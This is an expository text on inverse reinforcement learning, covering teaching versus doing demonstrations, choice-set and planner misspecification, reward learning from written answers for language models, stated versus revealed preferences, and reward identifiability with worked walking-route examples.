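Someone who wants a robot to learn from them has a reason to act differently than would be best if it weren't watching. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game between a human who knows the reward function and a robot that doesn't. Both players receive the human's reward, so the human gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning.

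In one example, a paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$, and only the human knows $\theta$. The human first makes two items in any combination. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

If $\theta$ is 0.49, an expert who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. A robot that expects this kind of expert concludes that staples are clearly better and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, the robot infers that the two are worth about the same and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human gives up 0.02 in the demonstration and gains 4.1 from what the robot makes. More generally, two staples followed by 90 are worth $92(1-\theta)$ in total, while the mixed strategy is worth 51. The mixed pair is therefore the better demonstration whenever $\theta$ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45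 to 0.55, although an expert who ignored the robot would choose it only when $\theta$ is exactly 0.5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated teachers steering a robot around a grid, with 500 random reward functions. The learner ran maximum entropy IRL, which assumes that demonstrators are trying to earn reward, not to teach. It still had lower regret after learning from teaching demonstrations than from expert ones. In their illustrated example, the expert goes straight to the best spot and stays there, while the teacher also visits the other good area, so the learner finds out about both.

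Teaching worked best when the learner assumed an intermediate $\beta$. A learner that assumes $\beta = 0$ learns nothing from behaviour. One that assumes a very high $\beta$, meaning a nearly faultless demonstrator, expects many different reward functions to produce the same trajectory, so the teacher cannot show which one is true.

These simulated teachers knew how the learner worked. The 2018 survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* cautions that a person may find it easier to perform a complicated robot task well than to teach it well, because teaching also requires thinking about how the robot learns.

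### Whether people teach this way

In simple tasks they do. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, give the example of cooking a chicken. A cook making dinner simply washes their hands after touching the raw meat, but a cook with a pupil makes sure the pupil sees it. In their model, a person who is showing picks a trajectory according to what an observer would conclude from it:

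$$P_{\text{show}}(\xi \mid r) \propto P(r \mid \xi)^{\alpha},$$

where $P(r \mid \xi)$ is the belief of an observer who thinks the person is merely doing the task, and $\alpha$ measures how strongly the person favours the most informative option.

In an example adapted from *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019), a learner wants to know whether grass matters to a person choosing between two 5-minute paths, one paved and one across grass. A walker who doesn't mind grass takes each path half the time, and one who does mind always takes the pavement. The learner initially considers both kinds of walker equally likely. Seeing the person on the grass makes the learner certain that grass is fine, while seeing them on the pavement lowers that belief to one third. A teacher with $\alpha = 1$ who wants to convey that grass is fine therefore walks on it three times out of four, and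 a teacher with a high $\alpha$ nearly always does.

Ho and colleagues ran two experiments with 60 Mechanical Turk workers each. In one, the reward was at one of three places on a grid. The "doing" group earned a bonus for reaching it, and the "showing" group earned a bonus if a partner who saw their path did well. For the two goals where the model predicted a difference, the showing group took the path that revealed more about the goal on an average of 1.82 of 3 trials, against 1.05 for the doing group. They did this even though any path that ended at the goal would have revealed its location.

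The other experiment used orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each colour was either safe or lost the player 2 points, which makes eight possible reward functions. People doing the task took efficient routes to the goal, while people showing it went out of their way to walk on safe coloured tiles and often looped back over them. The showing group revisited a tile 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for the doing group, but won about as many points because safe tiles carried no penalty. A standard IRL algorithm, which did not model teaching, recovered the true rewards better from the showing group's paths than from the doing group's.

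### Whether the learner should expect a lesson

A learner that knows it is being taught could in principle infer more. In the example with two paths, it could treat a walk on the pavement as near proof that grass is off limits, because a teacher would have used the grass if it were fine. But if the walker wasn't teaching and doesn't mind grass, they had an even chance of choosing the pavement anyway, and the learner has become confident of something false. The opposite mistake does less damage, because a learner that takes a lesson for an ordinary walk still moves towards the right conclusion, though with less confidence than it could have.

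Milli and Dragan prove that this asymmetry holds in any game where human and robot share a payoff. They call a person who is merely doing the task "literal" and one who is teaching "pedagogic", and use the same words for learners that expect each kind of person. Let $U(H, R)$ be the payoff for a human $H$ paired with a learner $R$. Then

$$U(H_{\text{ped}}, R_{\text{ped}}) \ge U(H_{\text{ped}}, R_{\text{lit}}) \ge U(H_{\text{lit}}, R_{\text{lit}}) \ge U(H_{\text{lit}}, R_{\text{ped}}).$$

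The left inequality holds because the pedagogic learner is by definition the best response to a pedagogic human. The middle one holds because the pedagogic human chooses behaviour that helps the literal learner at least as much as literal behaviour does. The right one holds because the literal learner is the best response to a literal human. So wrongly assuming a literal human is never worse than wrongly assuming a pedagogic one.

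According to the proof, the pedagogic learner should still do better than the literal one when people really are teaching. In Milli and Dragan's tests, it did do better with simulated teachers who followed the model exactly. But with the people who were trying to teach in the coloured-tile data, it identified the reward slightly less often than the literal learner, though the difference was not statistically significant.

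Part of the explanation is that not everyone who is told to teach does so. The pedagogic model described only 70% of these people better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with this mixture, the pedagogic learner's accuracy fell to 90% and the literal learner's hardly changed. But a pedagogic learner with 90% accuracy would still have beaten the literal one, so real teachers must also differ from the model in other ways that nobody has identified.

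A more accurate model of people does not necessarily improve a learner's inferences. Milli and Dragan gave the pedagogic learner a model that predicted the teachers' behaviour much better, and its inferences did not improve. They also constructed a small data set in which one model assigns the observed behaviour four times the probability that another does, but is worse at inferring what caused it. Literal interpretation seems the safer default for a learner that doesn't know whether it is being taught, though this evidence comes from one grid task.

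### Choosing the fewest demonstrations

In *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum (2018) study how few demonstrations a teacher needs when it can plan them all in advance. They treat this as a set cover problem, a standard computer science problem in which the goal is to find the fewest sets that together contain every item on a list. Here the items are inequalities on the reward weights, and each demonstration is a set of them.

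Suppose the walker also goes to the station from a school and from a shop. From the school, the options are 5 minutes with 2 metres of lawn or 8 minutes with none, and the walker takes the longer path, so $w \ge 1.5$. From the shop, they are 4 minutes with 2 metres or 9 minutes with none, and the walker crosses the grass, so $w \le 2.5$. From home, with only A, B and C available, the walker takes B. The algorithm then works as follows:

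1. Compute the best policy for the true reward, along with the total minutes and metres that would follow from each action in each state.
2. Write down every inequality the policy implies. Here they are $w \ge 1$, $w \le 3$, $w \ge 1.5$ and $w \le 2.5$.
3. Delete the redundant ones by linear programming, which leaves $w \ge 1.5$ and $w \le 2.5$.
4. Generate a demonstration from each starting place and note which of the remaining inequalities it implies. The walk from home implies neither.
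5. Pick the demonstration that covers the most uncovered inequalities, and repeat until none are left.

The lesson consists of the walks from the school and the shop. One unknown weight has at most two limits to convey, but eight or ten weights can have many, and one demonstration may convey several of them. Choosing demonstrations greedily may not find the smallest set, though Brown and Niekum prove a bound on how far it can fall short when the demonstrations contain no errors.

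The target is the set of all rewards that make the whole policy optimal. Any non-constant reward in this set leads to zero regret in the teaching environment. Larian and colleagues extend the method to lessons that span several environments.

An earlier method by Cakmak and Lopes (2012) chose demonstrations that shrank the volume of the feasible reward set, which it estimated by sampling random weights. Brown and Niekum compared the two on 20 random 9 × 9 grids with eight features, where each demonstration was a single action in a single state:

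| Method | Demonstrations chosen | Regret | Wrong actions | Computing time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Volume, 100,000 samples | 5.2 | 1.539 | 31% | 568 s |
| Volume, 10 million samples | 8.5 | 0.555 | 19% | 10,291 s |
| Set cover | 17.2 | 0.001 | 0.7% | 1 s |

The set-cover method runs roughly 600 to 10,000 times faster than the volume method. Its lessons are two to three times longer because the volume method stopped before it had taught the policy. One reason it stopped early is that when two actions are equally good and the teacher shows both, the inequalities combine into an equation. The feasible set then has zero volume, even if it still contains many rewards, and the method stops.

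The set-cover algorithm needs the true reward as an input, so a learner can't use it to decide what to ask, but it is a useful benchmark for how few examples could suffice. Brown and Niekum also built a learner that searches for rewards under which the examples look both optimal and well chosen. In a simulated ball-sorting task, it learned faster than ordinary Bayesian IRL, but the set-cover algorithm chose the examples. Milli and Dragan's results suggest that the advantage could disappear with human teachers, who choose examples less predictably.

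### Rewards from written answers

Developers of language models have large stores of questions paired with good written answers. They usually use these for supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce each answer word by word and infers no reward. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes learning a reward model from such answers as an alternative to using preference labels, which are noisy and expensive to collect.

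The choice set is now every text that someone could have written, so the learner cannot compute the denominator of the choice formula and instead samples alternatives from the language model. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) derives an update that raises the reward of the expert's answer and lowers the reward of the model's own answer to the same question. The model is then trained on the new reward, and the process repeats. In practice, the reward comes from a critic that compares the two answers to identify the expert's. The model receives a reward when the critic picks the model's answer instead. The critic can also label the pair a tie, which keeps training stable once the answers become hard to tell apart.

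Cai and colleagues compared this method with supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning on answers plus explanations the model had made up for them, and training directly on pairs in which the expert's answer counts as the better one. They report that accuracy improved over the best of these baselines by 13.7% on a number puzzle and 8.2% on mathematics problems. In poetry writing, judged by GPT-5, the win rate against the experts' poems rose by 19.1%. On the puzzle, the method nearly matched reinforcement learning with a program that checks the answers.

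In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) use answers that include the expert's reasoning, and score both the reasoning and the result. They point out that a critic trained only to separate expert text from model text may learn to recognise style. To prevent this, they count a model's reasoning as good if it reaches the expert's final answer, and they add deliberately corrupted expert reasoning to the bad examples. Taking the best of three versions of the learned reward in each case, it beat supervised fine-tuning in 7 of 9 combinations of model and task. The versions differed widely. For one model on school mathematics, accuracy was 86% when the critic scored only the end of the text, 38% when it scored every word, and 70% with supervised fine-tuning. Matching the expert's final answer is also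 close to using an answer key, which doesn't exist for an essay or a poem. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) proposes a method that needs neither expert reasoning nor correctness labels.

These results measure the trained model, so they are weak evidence of whether the reward itself is right. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) tests the reward more directly on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model gives the preferred of two responses the higher score. A reward model trained by IRL on written answers did better than both the reward implicit in a fine-tuned model and a model trained with SPIN, which teaches a model to favour the written answers over its own.

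The assumption that the example is better than every alternative is weakest here. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) points out that a mathematics question can have millions of equally valid solutions that differ only in wording. The fact that the expert wrote one of them is not evidence that the others are worse. A critic rewarded for identifying the expert's answer may still mark the others down, and it would mark down even a better answer if it could tell that the expert hadn't written it. Allowing ties solves only part of the problem.

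In both 2025 experiments that had no checking program, the baselines used the same kind of written answers as the new methods. The experiments therefore show that IRL can get more out of existing examples, but not whether an expert's next hour would be better spent writing answers or comparing them.

### When the task is hard to perform

Learning from requested examples depends on someone being able to produce good ones. Leading a robot along a path is easy, but steering a robot arm with a joystick is harder, because a typical arm has six or seven joints and the joystick moves it in only two or three directions at a time. A person may know what a good movement looks like and still produce a slow, jerky one.

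If the errors are random, the learner can allow for them with a lower $\beta$ and ask for more examples. Published measurements of how noisy demonstrations are can help in setting $\beta$. Errors that always go the same way are worse. Suppose the walker steers the delivery robot by remote control and settles for route C because the controls are too coarse for the tight turn on route B. A learner that assumes all three routes were possible, with $\beta = 1$, gives $w = 4$ a probability of 73% after one such demonstration and 96% after three. It attributes the choice to the walker's feelings about grass, when the controls caused it. Similarly, someone who swings a robot arm wide around a vase because they can't judge the distance will seem to want wide clearances everywhere.

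The learner could correct for this given the set of movements the person can make, but that set is hard to determine. Using feedback that requires less skill is often simpler. A push needs to be right at only one moment, and a comparison requires no steering, which is why Christiano and colleagues used comparisons for the backflip. However, each comparison yields only one inequality, whereas a competent demonstration would have yielded dozens.

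## Behaviour observed without a request

The walker's phone logs every trip to the station. Collecting this data takes little effort, since the walker only has to carry the phone, and the walker isn't trying to teach anything, which might distort the data. But the log doesn't record which routes the walker considered, what the walker believed about each one, which ones the walker could take, or how the walker planned, so all of this has to be inferred. A request for an example can at least explain the options and what the example is for.

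A learner can infer the wrong reward if it is mistaken about which options a person knew. A walker who minds the grass more than the earlier one, with $w = 5$, values routes A, B and C at −19, −11 and −9, so C is best. But this walker has never heard of C, so they take B every morning. A learner that assumes they knew all three routes and always chose the best one concludes that $w$ is at least 1 and at most 3. It gets the upper limit wrong because it treats the walker as having rejected C.

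Allowing for noise doesn't help. Suppose the learner starts with equal belief in $w = 0.5$, 2 and 5, takes $\beta$ to be 1, and sees B on five mornings in a row. Its robot then takes the route with the highest expected reward:

| Routes the learner thinks the walker considered | Belief in w = 0.5 | Belief in w = 2 | Belief in w = 5 (true) | Robot takes | Regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
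| A and B (correct) | 0.1% | 35% | 65% | C | 0 |
| A, B and C | 1% | 99% | 0.02% | B | 2 |
| B and C | 76% | 24% | 0.003% | A | 10 |

A learner might end up in the bottom row if it assumed that nobody would consider crossing 3 metres of lawn. That assumption excludes the only route worse than B for someone who cares about grass, so B looks like the worst option available to such a person, and the learner infers that this walker doesn't care much about grass.

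### Which errors about the options do most harm

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because they noticed only its flashy wrapping. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered the cheaper, larger packet will infer that they like flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

Their experiment used four 20 × 20 grids with a goal and patches of lava. The simulated person gave the best demonstration from their own choice set, and the robot interpreted it using a different set. For each kind of mismatch the experimenters drew six random pairs of sets per grid, which makes 24 runs:

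| Who had the best option | The robot's assumed set, compared with the person's | Mean regret |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both | Smaller | 0.04 |
| Both | Larger | −0.04 |
| Both | Partly overlapping | −0.001 |
| Only the robot's set | Larger | 0.228 |
| Only the robot's set | Partly overlapping | 2.059 |

Regret here is the reward lost compared with a robot given the person's real choice set. It can be negative because a robot with the wrong choice set sometimes does better by luck. For example, a walker with $w = 2$ takes B whether or not they know about C. A learner that wrongly assumes they knew about C infers that $w$ is at most 3. The walker's choice doesn't justify that limit, but it happens to be correct.

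If the person would give the same demonstration from either set, swapping the two sets turns any loss into an equal gain, which is why the figures of 0.04 and −0.04 are equal and opposite. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is therefore zero when each set is equally likely to be the person's or the robot's.

The worst case is the bottom row of the walker's table, where the person's choice can be the worst item on the robot's list. The robot then moves its belief directly away from the truth. The mean regret of 2.059 is imprecise, though, because the standard deviation of 6.4 implies a standard error of about 1.3. The median regret was zero for every kind of mismatch, and one run reached 24.7.

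Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a large assumed choice set, which makes this worst case less likely. For the walker with $w = 5$, adding A to the learner's list cuts the regret from 10 to 2. Some regret remains because a large set also treats people as having rejected options they never thought of. The researchers acknowledge that random choice sets are unrealistic. In one further grid, they gave the simulated person a more human bias, considering only routes that ended at the goal. A route that avoided the lava altogether ended elsewhere, so the person demonstrated a long route through lava, and the robot's regret was 0.666.

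### Beliefs, delays and long plans

A learner with the right list of routes can still be wrong about the walker's beliefs. Suppose the walker with $w = 5$ knows about C but thinks it takes 15 minutes. They rate it at −15 and take B, a choice consistent with any $w$ from 1 to 9. A learner that assumes the walker knows the true time of 9 minutes again concludes that $w$ is at most 3.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues that reward learning regularly absorbs beliefs, biases and "visceral factors" (such as hunger) into the reward it infers. The usual methods assume that people are fully informed and make only random errors, so they treat these influences as part of the reward. The learned reward therefore reflects the person's whole state of mind at the time, including their preferences.

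Planning errors can be just as misleading. Suppose the walker has nine mornings to renew a travel pass. Renewing takes 10 minutes in a queue and saves 22 minutes later. The walker has present bias, so they count everything after today at half its value. To them, renewing today is worth $-10 + 22/2 = 1$, while renewing tomorrow is worth $(-10 + 22)/2 = 6$. They put it off for eight mornings and renew on the ninth, when the only alternative is not renewing.

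If renewing early is even slightly better than renewing late, someone who plans consistently renews on the first morning or never. A learner that assumes consistent planning therefore treats each delay as evidence that the pass is worth less than 10 minutes to the walker. By the eighth morning it may assign this a probability close to 1, and it can treat the renewal on the ninth as a mistake.

Long plans can mislead a learner because a wrong account of what someone wants can predict nearly everything they do. Suppose a walker spends 49 mornings on a slow, hilly route to get fit for a race on the 50th day. A learner that infers the walker enjoys hills predicts 49 of the 50 days correctly. A learner that infers the walker is training for a race, but places it on the 48th day, gets the last three days wrong and predicts only 47 correctly. Anyone who chooses between them by predictive accuracy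 will choose the first, and a robot using it will keep leading the walker uphill after the race is over.

Logs often omit the evidence that would correct this. A walker's phone may have recorded every training walk but missed the race because the walker left it at home that day. Records of many people at one moment are even worse. If a counter shows that 60% of people take path B every day, the same 60% may always take it, or everyone may take it three days in five, and people would want different things from their paths in the two cases.

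### Separating what people want from how they plan

A learner can correct for present bias if its model of the person includes that bias. In 2015, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman built learners that estimate particular biases, including this one, together with the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that a learner cannot work out both a person's biases and what they want from behaviour without being told which biases to look for.

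They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which stands for whatever turns wants into behaviour, including every bias and blind spot. The learner sees only the resulting policy, $\pi = p(R)$. To make its job as easy as possible, they assume that it already knows what the person would do in every situation. Several pairs still fit a walker who takes B:

| What the walker wants | How the walker plans | What a robot with that reward does |
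| --- | --- | --- |
| To save time and grass (w = 2) | Picks the best route | Takes B |
| To waste time and ruin grass (the same reward with its sign reversed) | Picks the worst route | Takes A |
| Nothing (a reward of zero) | Takes B regardless | Anything at all |
| To do exactly what the walker does | Picks the best next action | Takes B, even after a better path opens |

If the planner that turns reward into behaviour is unknown, any reward function fits any behaviour. For any reward function $R$ and observed policy $\pi$, one can define a planner that ignores $R$ and outputs $\pi$. Everitt and colleagues (2017) proved that, whatever the robot does, some reward function makes its regret at least half of the largest regret possible. The observed behaviour can't rule that function out. Watching the person in more places doesn't help, because the planner and the reward can together match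 the behaviour in all of them. Even a learner with the right planner can't tell some reward functions apart, and not knowing the planner adds to this ambiguity.

Most of the table looks absurd, and the normal response to absurd explanations is to prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that generates something. Their argument that this doesn't help has four steps:

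1. Any program for a pair that fits the behaviour becomes a program for the behaviour itself with one short addition, which runs the planner on the reward. So no such pair can be much simpler than the behaviour.
2. A program for the behaviour needs only a few extra lines to become "do this regardless", paired with a reward of zero. A few other lines produce a reward of 1 for each action the person would take, paired with a planner that picks the best immediate action.
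3. These degenerate pairs are therefore among the simplest that fit.
4. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward adds very little to any program, so the walker who wants the opposite and plans backwards is about as simple as the sensible one.

"A few lines" means lines in an ordinary programming language, since one could always invent a language in which the sensible pair is a single symbol. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't favour the sensible pair either, because "do this regardless" runs as fast as the behaviour it reproduces.

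Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones. A full account of someone's irrationality has to specify the size of every bias and explain, for example, why an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Judgements of what is rational also vary between cultures, and the same person may change their mind.

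### Replies to the argument

Critics of the conjecture argue that a sensible pair could be very complex and still be the simplest way to generate the behaviour, because the behaviour of a person with wants and biases is complex too. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that the sensible pair contains information the behaviour lacks, such as which acts count as mistakes. But that information adds complexity only if it is hard to derive from the behaviour, and their best evidence for this is that nobody has managed it yet. The critics seem to be right that the conjecture is unsupported.

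The fourth step doesn't depend on the conjecture, though. Even if the sensible pair is the simplest of all, its reversed version is almost as simple. A common simplicity prior halves the probability of an explanation for every extra bit of program. If reversing the signs adds 5 bits, and the learner considers only these two pairs, it assigns a 3% probability to the walker wanting the exact opposite of what they seem to want. If it adds 20 bits, the probability is about one in a million. No amount of watching will change either figure. So simplicity may favour the sensible pair, but the size of the advantage depends on the choice of programming language and has nothing to do with the walker.

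Another objection is that the same argument would apply to physics, where simplicity seems to work well enough. Physicists explain events by laws and starting conditions, but a single law that listed every event would explain them too. Part of the answer is that physicists mostly want predictions. All four pairs in the table give the same predictions in every situation, real or hypothetical, so any of them could be used to predict the walker. A robot needs the right split because it keeps the reward and discards the planner. But a physicist who asks what would have followed from different starting conditions also needs the right split, so this doesn't fully answer the objection.

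In practice, everyone starts with assumptions. Using the choice formula with a positive $\beta$ means assuming that people pick better options more often than worse ones, which rules out the backwards walker. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this. They call such premises normative assumptions and point out that people must share some, because they often agree about what somebody else wants. They also approve of a method that starts from noisy rationality and then adapts its planner to fit a person's systematic errors. Their result means that these assumptions have to come from somewhere other than the behaviour.

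Asking people what they like still requires an assumption about how their behaviour relates to their preferences. Saying "I like short walks" is itself behaviour, and someone who consistently acted against their own preferences would say it when they liked long ones. The learner therefore has to assume that people mostly mean what they say. This is a much weaker assumption than assuming that a commuter knew every route, had accurate beliefs about each, and planned without error.

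Looking at how someone reached a decision could help too. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann's appendix, Alice calls Bob's bet in a poker game. She may want to win money and be judging by the cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and be judging by his confident manner. In this hand the two rewards are exact opposites but lead to the same action. Her reasoning would differ, so anyone who could follow it would know which she wanted. If Alice is human, following her reasoning would mean interpreting her brain activity, which raises the same difficulty of knowing what the parts stand for.

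### A similar result in economics

Economists had already found a version of this problem in dynamic discrete choice models, where someone repeatedly picks from a few actions with lasting effects. The classic example is *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* by John Rust (1987). Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, decided each month which engines to replace. Rust used those decisions to infer how Zurcher weighed the cost of a new engine against the cost of running an old one.

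The probabilities in Rust's model have the same exponential form as in IRL. If $Q(s,a)$ is the long-run value of action $a$ in state $s$, $a_0$ is some reference action, and $\beta$ is 1, then

$$\ln \frac{P(a \mid s)}{P(a_0 \mid s)} = Q(s,a) - Q(s,a_0).$$

Unlimited data would reveal the left side exactly, but the right side combines an action's immediate reward with the value of everything it leads to later. Suppose Zurcher is as likely to replace an engine as to keep it when replacement costs 10 and saves $u$ in every later month. Then $u\gamma/(1-\gamma) = 10$, where $\gamma$ is his monthly discount factor. The monthly saving is 1.11 if $\gamma$ is 0.9 and 10 if $\gamma$ is 0.5. His decisions about this engine fit a patient man with a small monthly saving and an impatient man with a large one equally well.

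Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar showed in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (2002) that the researcher must supply the discount rate, the distribution of the unobserved influences on each choice, and the payoff of one reference action in every state before the data can determine the remaining payoffs. Their problem was easier than Armstrong and Mindermann's, because these models assume that Zurcher planned optimally and knew how engines wear out, but his choices alone still did not identify his payoffs.

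### Evidence in the state of a room

A learner can sometimes infer preferences without a log. Shah and colleagues argue that when a robot arrives in a house that people have been living in and arranging, its state is already optimised for what those people want. Unlike a log, this state can reveal preferences that nobody remembers to mention because they are already met.

To use a state $s$ as evidence, the learner considers every past that could have led to it and adds up their probabilities:

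$$P(s \mid r) = \sum_{\xi \text{ ending in } s} P(\xi \mid r).$$

Suppose rain smoothed the lawn five mornings ago, anyone who takes route A leaves footprints, and the robot finds none. If the walker with $\beta = 1$ knows all three routes and has walked every morning since, the chance of finding no footprints is 0.2% for $w = 0.5$, 62% for $w = 2$ and almost 100% for $w = 4$. If the robot started with equal belief in these three values of $w$, it now gives them 0.1%, 38% and 61%. It has learned not to cut across the lawn, although no one told it that the lawn mattered and it never saw anybody walk. It can't tell whether the walker minds the grass moderately or a lot, because both kinds of walker rarely take route A.

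Jeon and colleagues treat the same evidence more directly, as a choice among possible states. Each state represents all the histories that could have produced it, with each history equally likely.

Both versions depend on what the robot assumes about the past. If the walker was on holiday all week, the smooth lawn is no evidence about $w$, but a robot that doesn't know about the holiday will still nearly rule out $w = 0.5$. The robot also has to know that walking on wet grass leaves marks. Shah and colleagues' algorithm, which builds on a version of maximum entropy IRL, inferred both which side effects to avoid and how people like a place organised. But they tested it in small environments designed to show those properties, so the results show that the idea can work but are weak evidence that it would work in a real house.

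### When people act one way and answer another

Researchers have compared what people do with what they say they want in a few settings, including driving. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, had 15 students drive a simulator along a 9.6-mile track. The students later returned as passengers for four driving tasks, each in four styles: their own, an aggressive one, a defensive one and another participant's. The researchers did not tell them that one style was their own, and changed the scenery, shuffled the tasks and smoothed the steering to make it harder to recognise.

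The passengers preferred a more defensive driving style than their own (p = 0.012), though they tended to think they were choosing their own. On each task, 80% to 93% preferred the style they thought was closest to theirs, but 46% to 67% failed to identify which style was actually closest. The defensiveness of the style they preferred correlated strongly with that of the style they thought was their own (0.86), which correlated at only 0.40 with that of their actual style.

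The evidence that people prefer a more defensive driving style than their own is weaker than the p-value suggests, because the test treated each person's choices on different tasks as separate data points, though there were only 15 people. Only nine of them preferred another style on any task. The difference was significant on only two of the four tasks, and on one of the others the preferred style was on average more aggressive than people's own driving. Basu and colleagues also note that the simulator didn't move, so passengers may have misjudged speed.

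The students' driving and their answers may also differ because they concern different roles. A driver is in control and a passenger isn't, and earlier research had found that people prefer lower speeds when someone else is driving. IRL could therefore perfectly recover a person's reward for driving and still produce a car they dislike riding in. If so, the students' driving and their answers were both accurate, and the mistake would be to use one reward for both roles.

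Social media platforms choose what to show by predicting engagement, such as replies, shares and time spent on a post, and so treat engagement as a sign of what people want. In a larger comparison, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) audited this practice on Twitter (now X) in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the engagement algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, and the researchers added the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then saw all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

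Users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility to the other political side (by 0.24). Yet Twitter had found in its own experiments that people spend more time on the platform with the algorithm than without it.

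Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each user from the ten tweets the user had rated highest out of about twenty. It contained less anger and less partisan material than the algorithm's feed. Nearly all the drop in partisan material came from removing tweets by the other political side. Hostility towards the user's own side fell, but hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Each feed drew on only about twenty tweets, half of them picked by the engagement algorithm, so the exercise can't show what a whole platform run on stated preferences would look like. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

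In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared the values expressed in the feeds of 715 American users with the values those users said they held. The researchers call engagement at best an indirect proxy for stated values.

### Which should count

The case for learning from behaviour is old in economics, where Paul Samuelson's theory of revealed preference derives what people want from what they choose. People bear the consequences of their choices but not of their survey answers. Basu and colleagues' participants often couldn't recognise their own driving, so their descriptions of it would have been unreliable. Stated preferences are also biased. For example, the feed built from users' ratings kept the hostility they were comfortable with.

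Defenders of stated preferences reply that much behaviour is automatic. A reader may linger on an infuriating tweet without wanting another one, whereas a direct question gives them a moment to think. Agan and colleagues (2023) found support for this on Facebook, where ranking posts by engagement showed people more from their own race or religion than ranking by stated preferences did. Milli and colleagues found the opposite pattern for political groups, so reflection does not reliably remove this kind of bias. People may still favour their own political side after thinking about it.

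When the two kinds of evidence disagree, which one to trust depends on the cause. If the person lacked information, the learner can supply it and observe again. For example, a walker who is told about route C switches to it if $w = 5$ but stays on B if $w = 2$. If the disagreement comes from a change of role, the learner should use evidence from the role the person will actually have, which for a self-driving car is that of a passenger.

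The angry tweets are harder to interpret, because a reader who lingers on them and asks for fewer could be described as enjoying anger and not admitting it, or as wanting calm and getting distracted. Both descriptions predict the same clicks and survey answers. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument matters in practice here, because whoever designs the feed has to choose which description to act on, and collecting more of the same data won't show which is right.

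## What unlimited data of each kind can and cannot identify

Several reward functions may fit the data equally well, even if the learner has unlimited data and a correct model of how the person plans, which behaviour alone can't reveal. For most of the common data sources, Skalse and colleagues worked out which reward functions can't be told apart and when the differences between them matter.

They treat a data source as a function $f$ that takes a reward function and returns the data that a person with that reward would produce in the long run. Two reward functions belong to the same group if $f$ returns the same data for both, and unlimited data only tell the learner which group contains the true reward. The learner's purpose, such as finding the best policy, is a second function $g$, which groups reward functions by the result they lead to. The data are good enough for the purpose if

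$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R_1) = g(R_2).$$

Watching a faultless walker choose among routes A, B and C shows only which of three groups $w$ belongs to, one for each route. That is enough for a robot that will use the same three paths. But once the 4.5-minute shortcut opens, the best route is no longer the same for every $w$ in the group for B (between 1 and 3), because the shortcut is better than B when $w$ is below 1.5. If the walker chooses B, watching more mornings on the old paths can't show whether $w$ is below 1.5.

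### Potential shaping

One way to change a reward function without changing any decision is to pay the robot for reaching a place and charge it for leaving. Potential shaping does this systematically. It assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, to each state, with zero for states where the task ends, and changes the reward for each step to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

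Consider a walk of two steps, from the door to a bench and from the bench to the station, with a reward of −4 for each step and a discount rate of 0.9. A potential of 10 at the bench and 0 elsewhere adds $0.9 \times 10 = 9$ to the first step and takes 10 from the second:

| Reward function | Door to bench | Bench to station | Discounted total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | −4 | −4 | −4 + 0.9 × (−4) = −7.6 |
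| After shaping | 5 | −14 | 5 + 0.9 × (−14) = −7.6 |

The 10 subtracted on leaving the state comes one step later, so it is discounted to 9 and cancels the reward added on entering. The same cancellation happens at every state along a longer trajectory, so the total changes only by $-\Phi(\text{start})$. Trajectories from the same starting state all shift by the same amount, so comparing them doesn't reveal the change. A learner that also compares trajectories from different starting states can detect it, unless those states all have the same potential.

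Watching the walker doesn't reveal it either, because shaping lowers the long-run value of every action at a place by that place's potential. The differences in value between actions, which determine the walker's choices, therefore stay the same.

Comparisons of fragments do reveal it. Under the original reward, the walker should pick each half of the walk 50% of the time. The shaped reward makes the first half worth 19 more than the second, so the walker should almost always pick the first.

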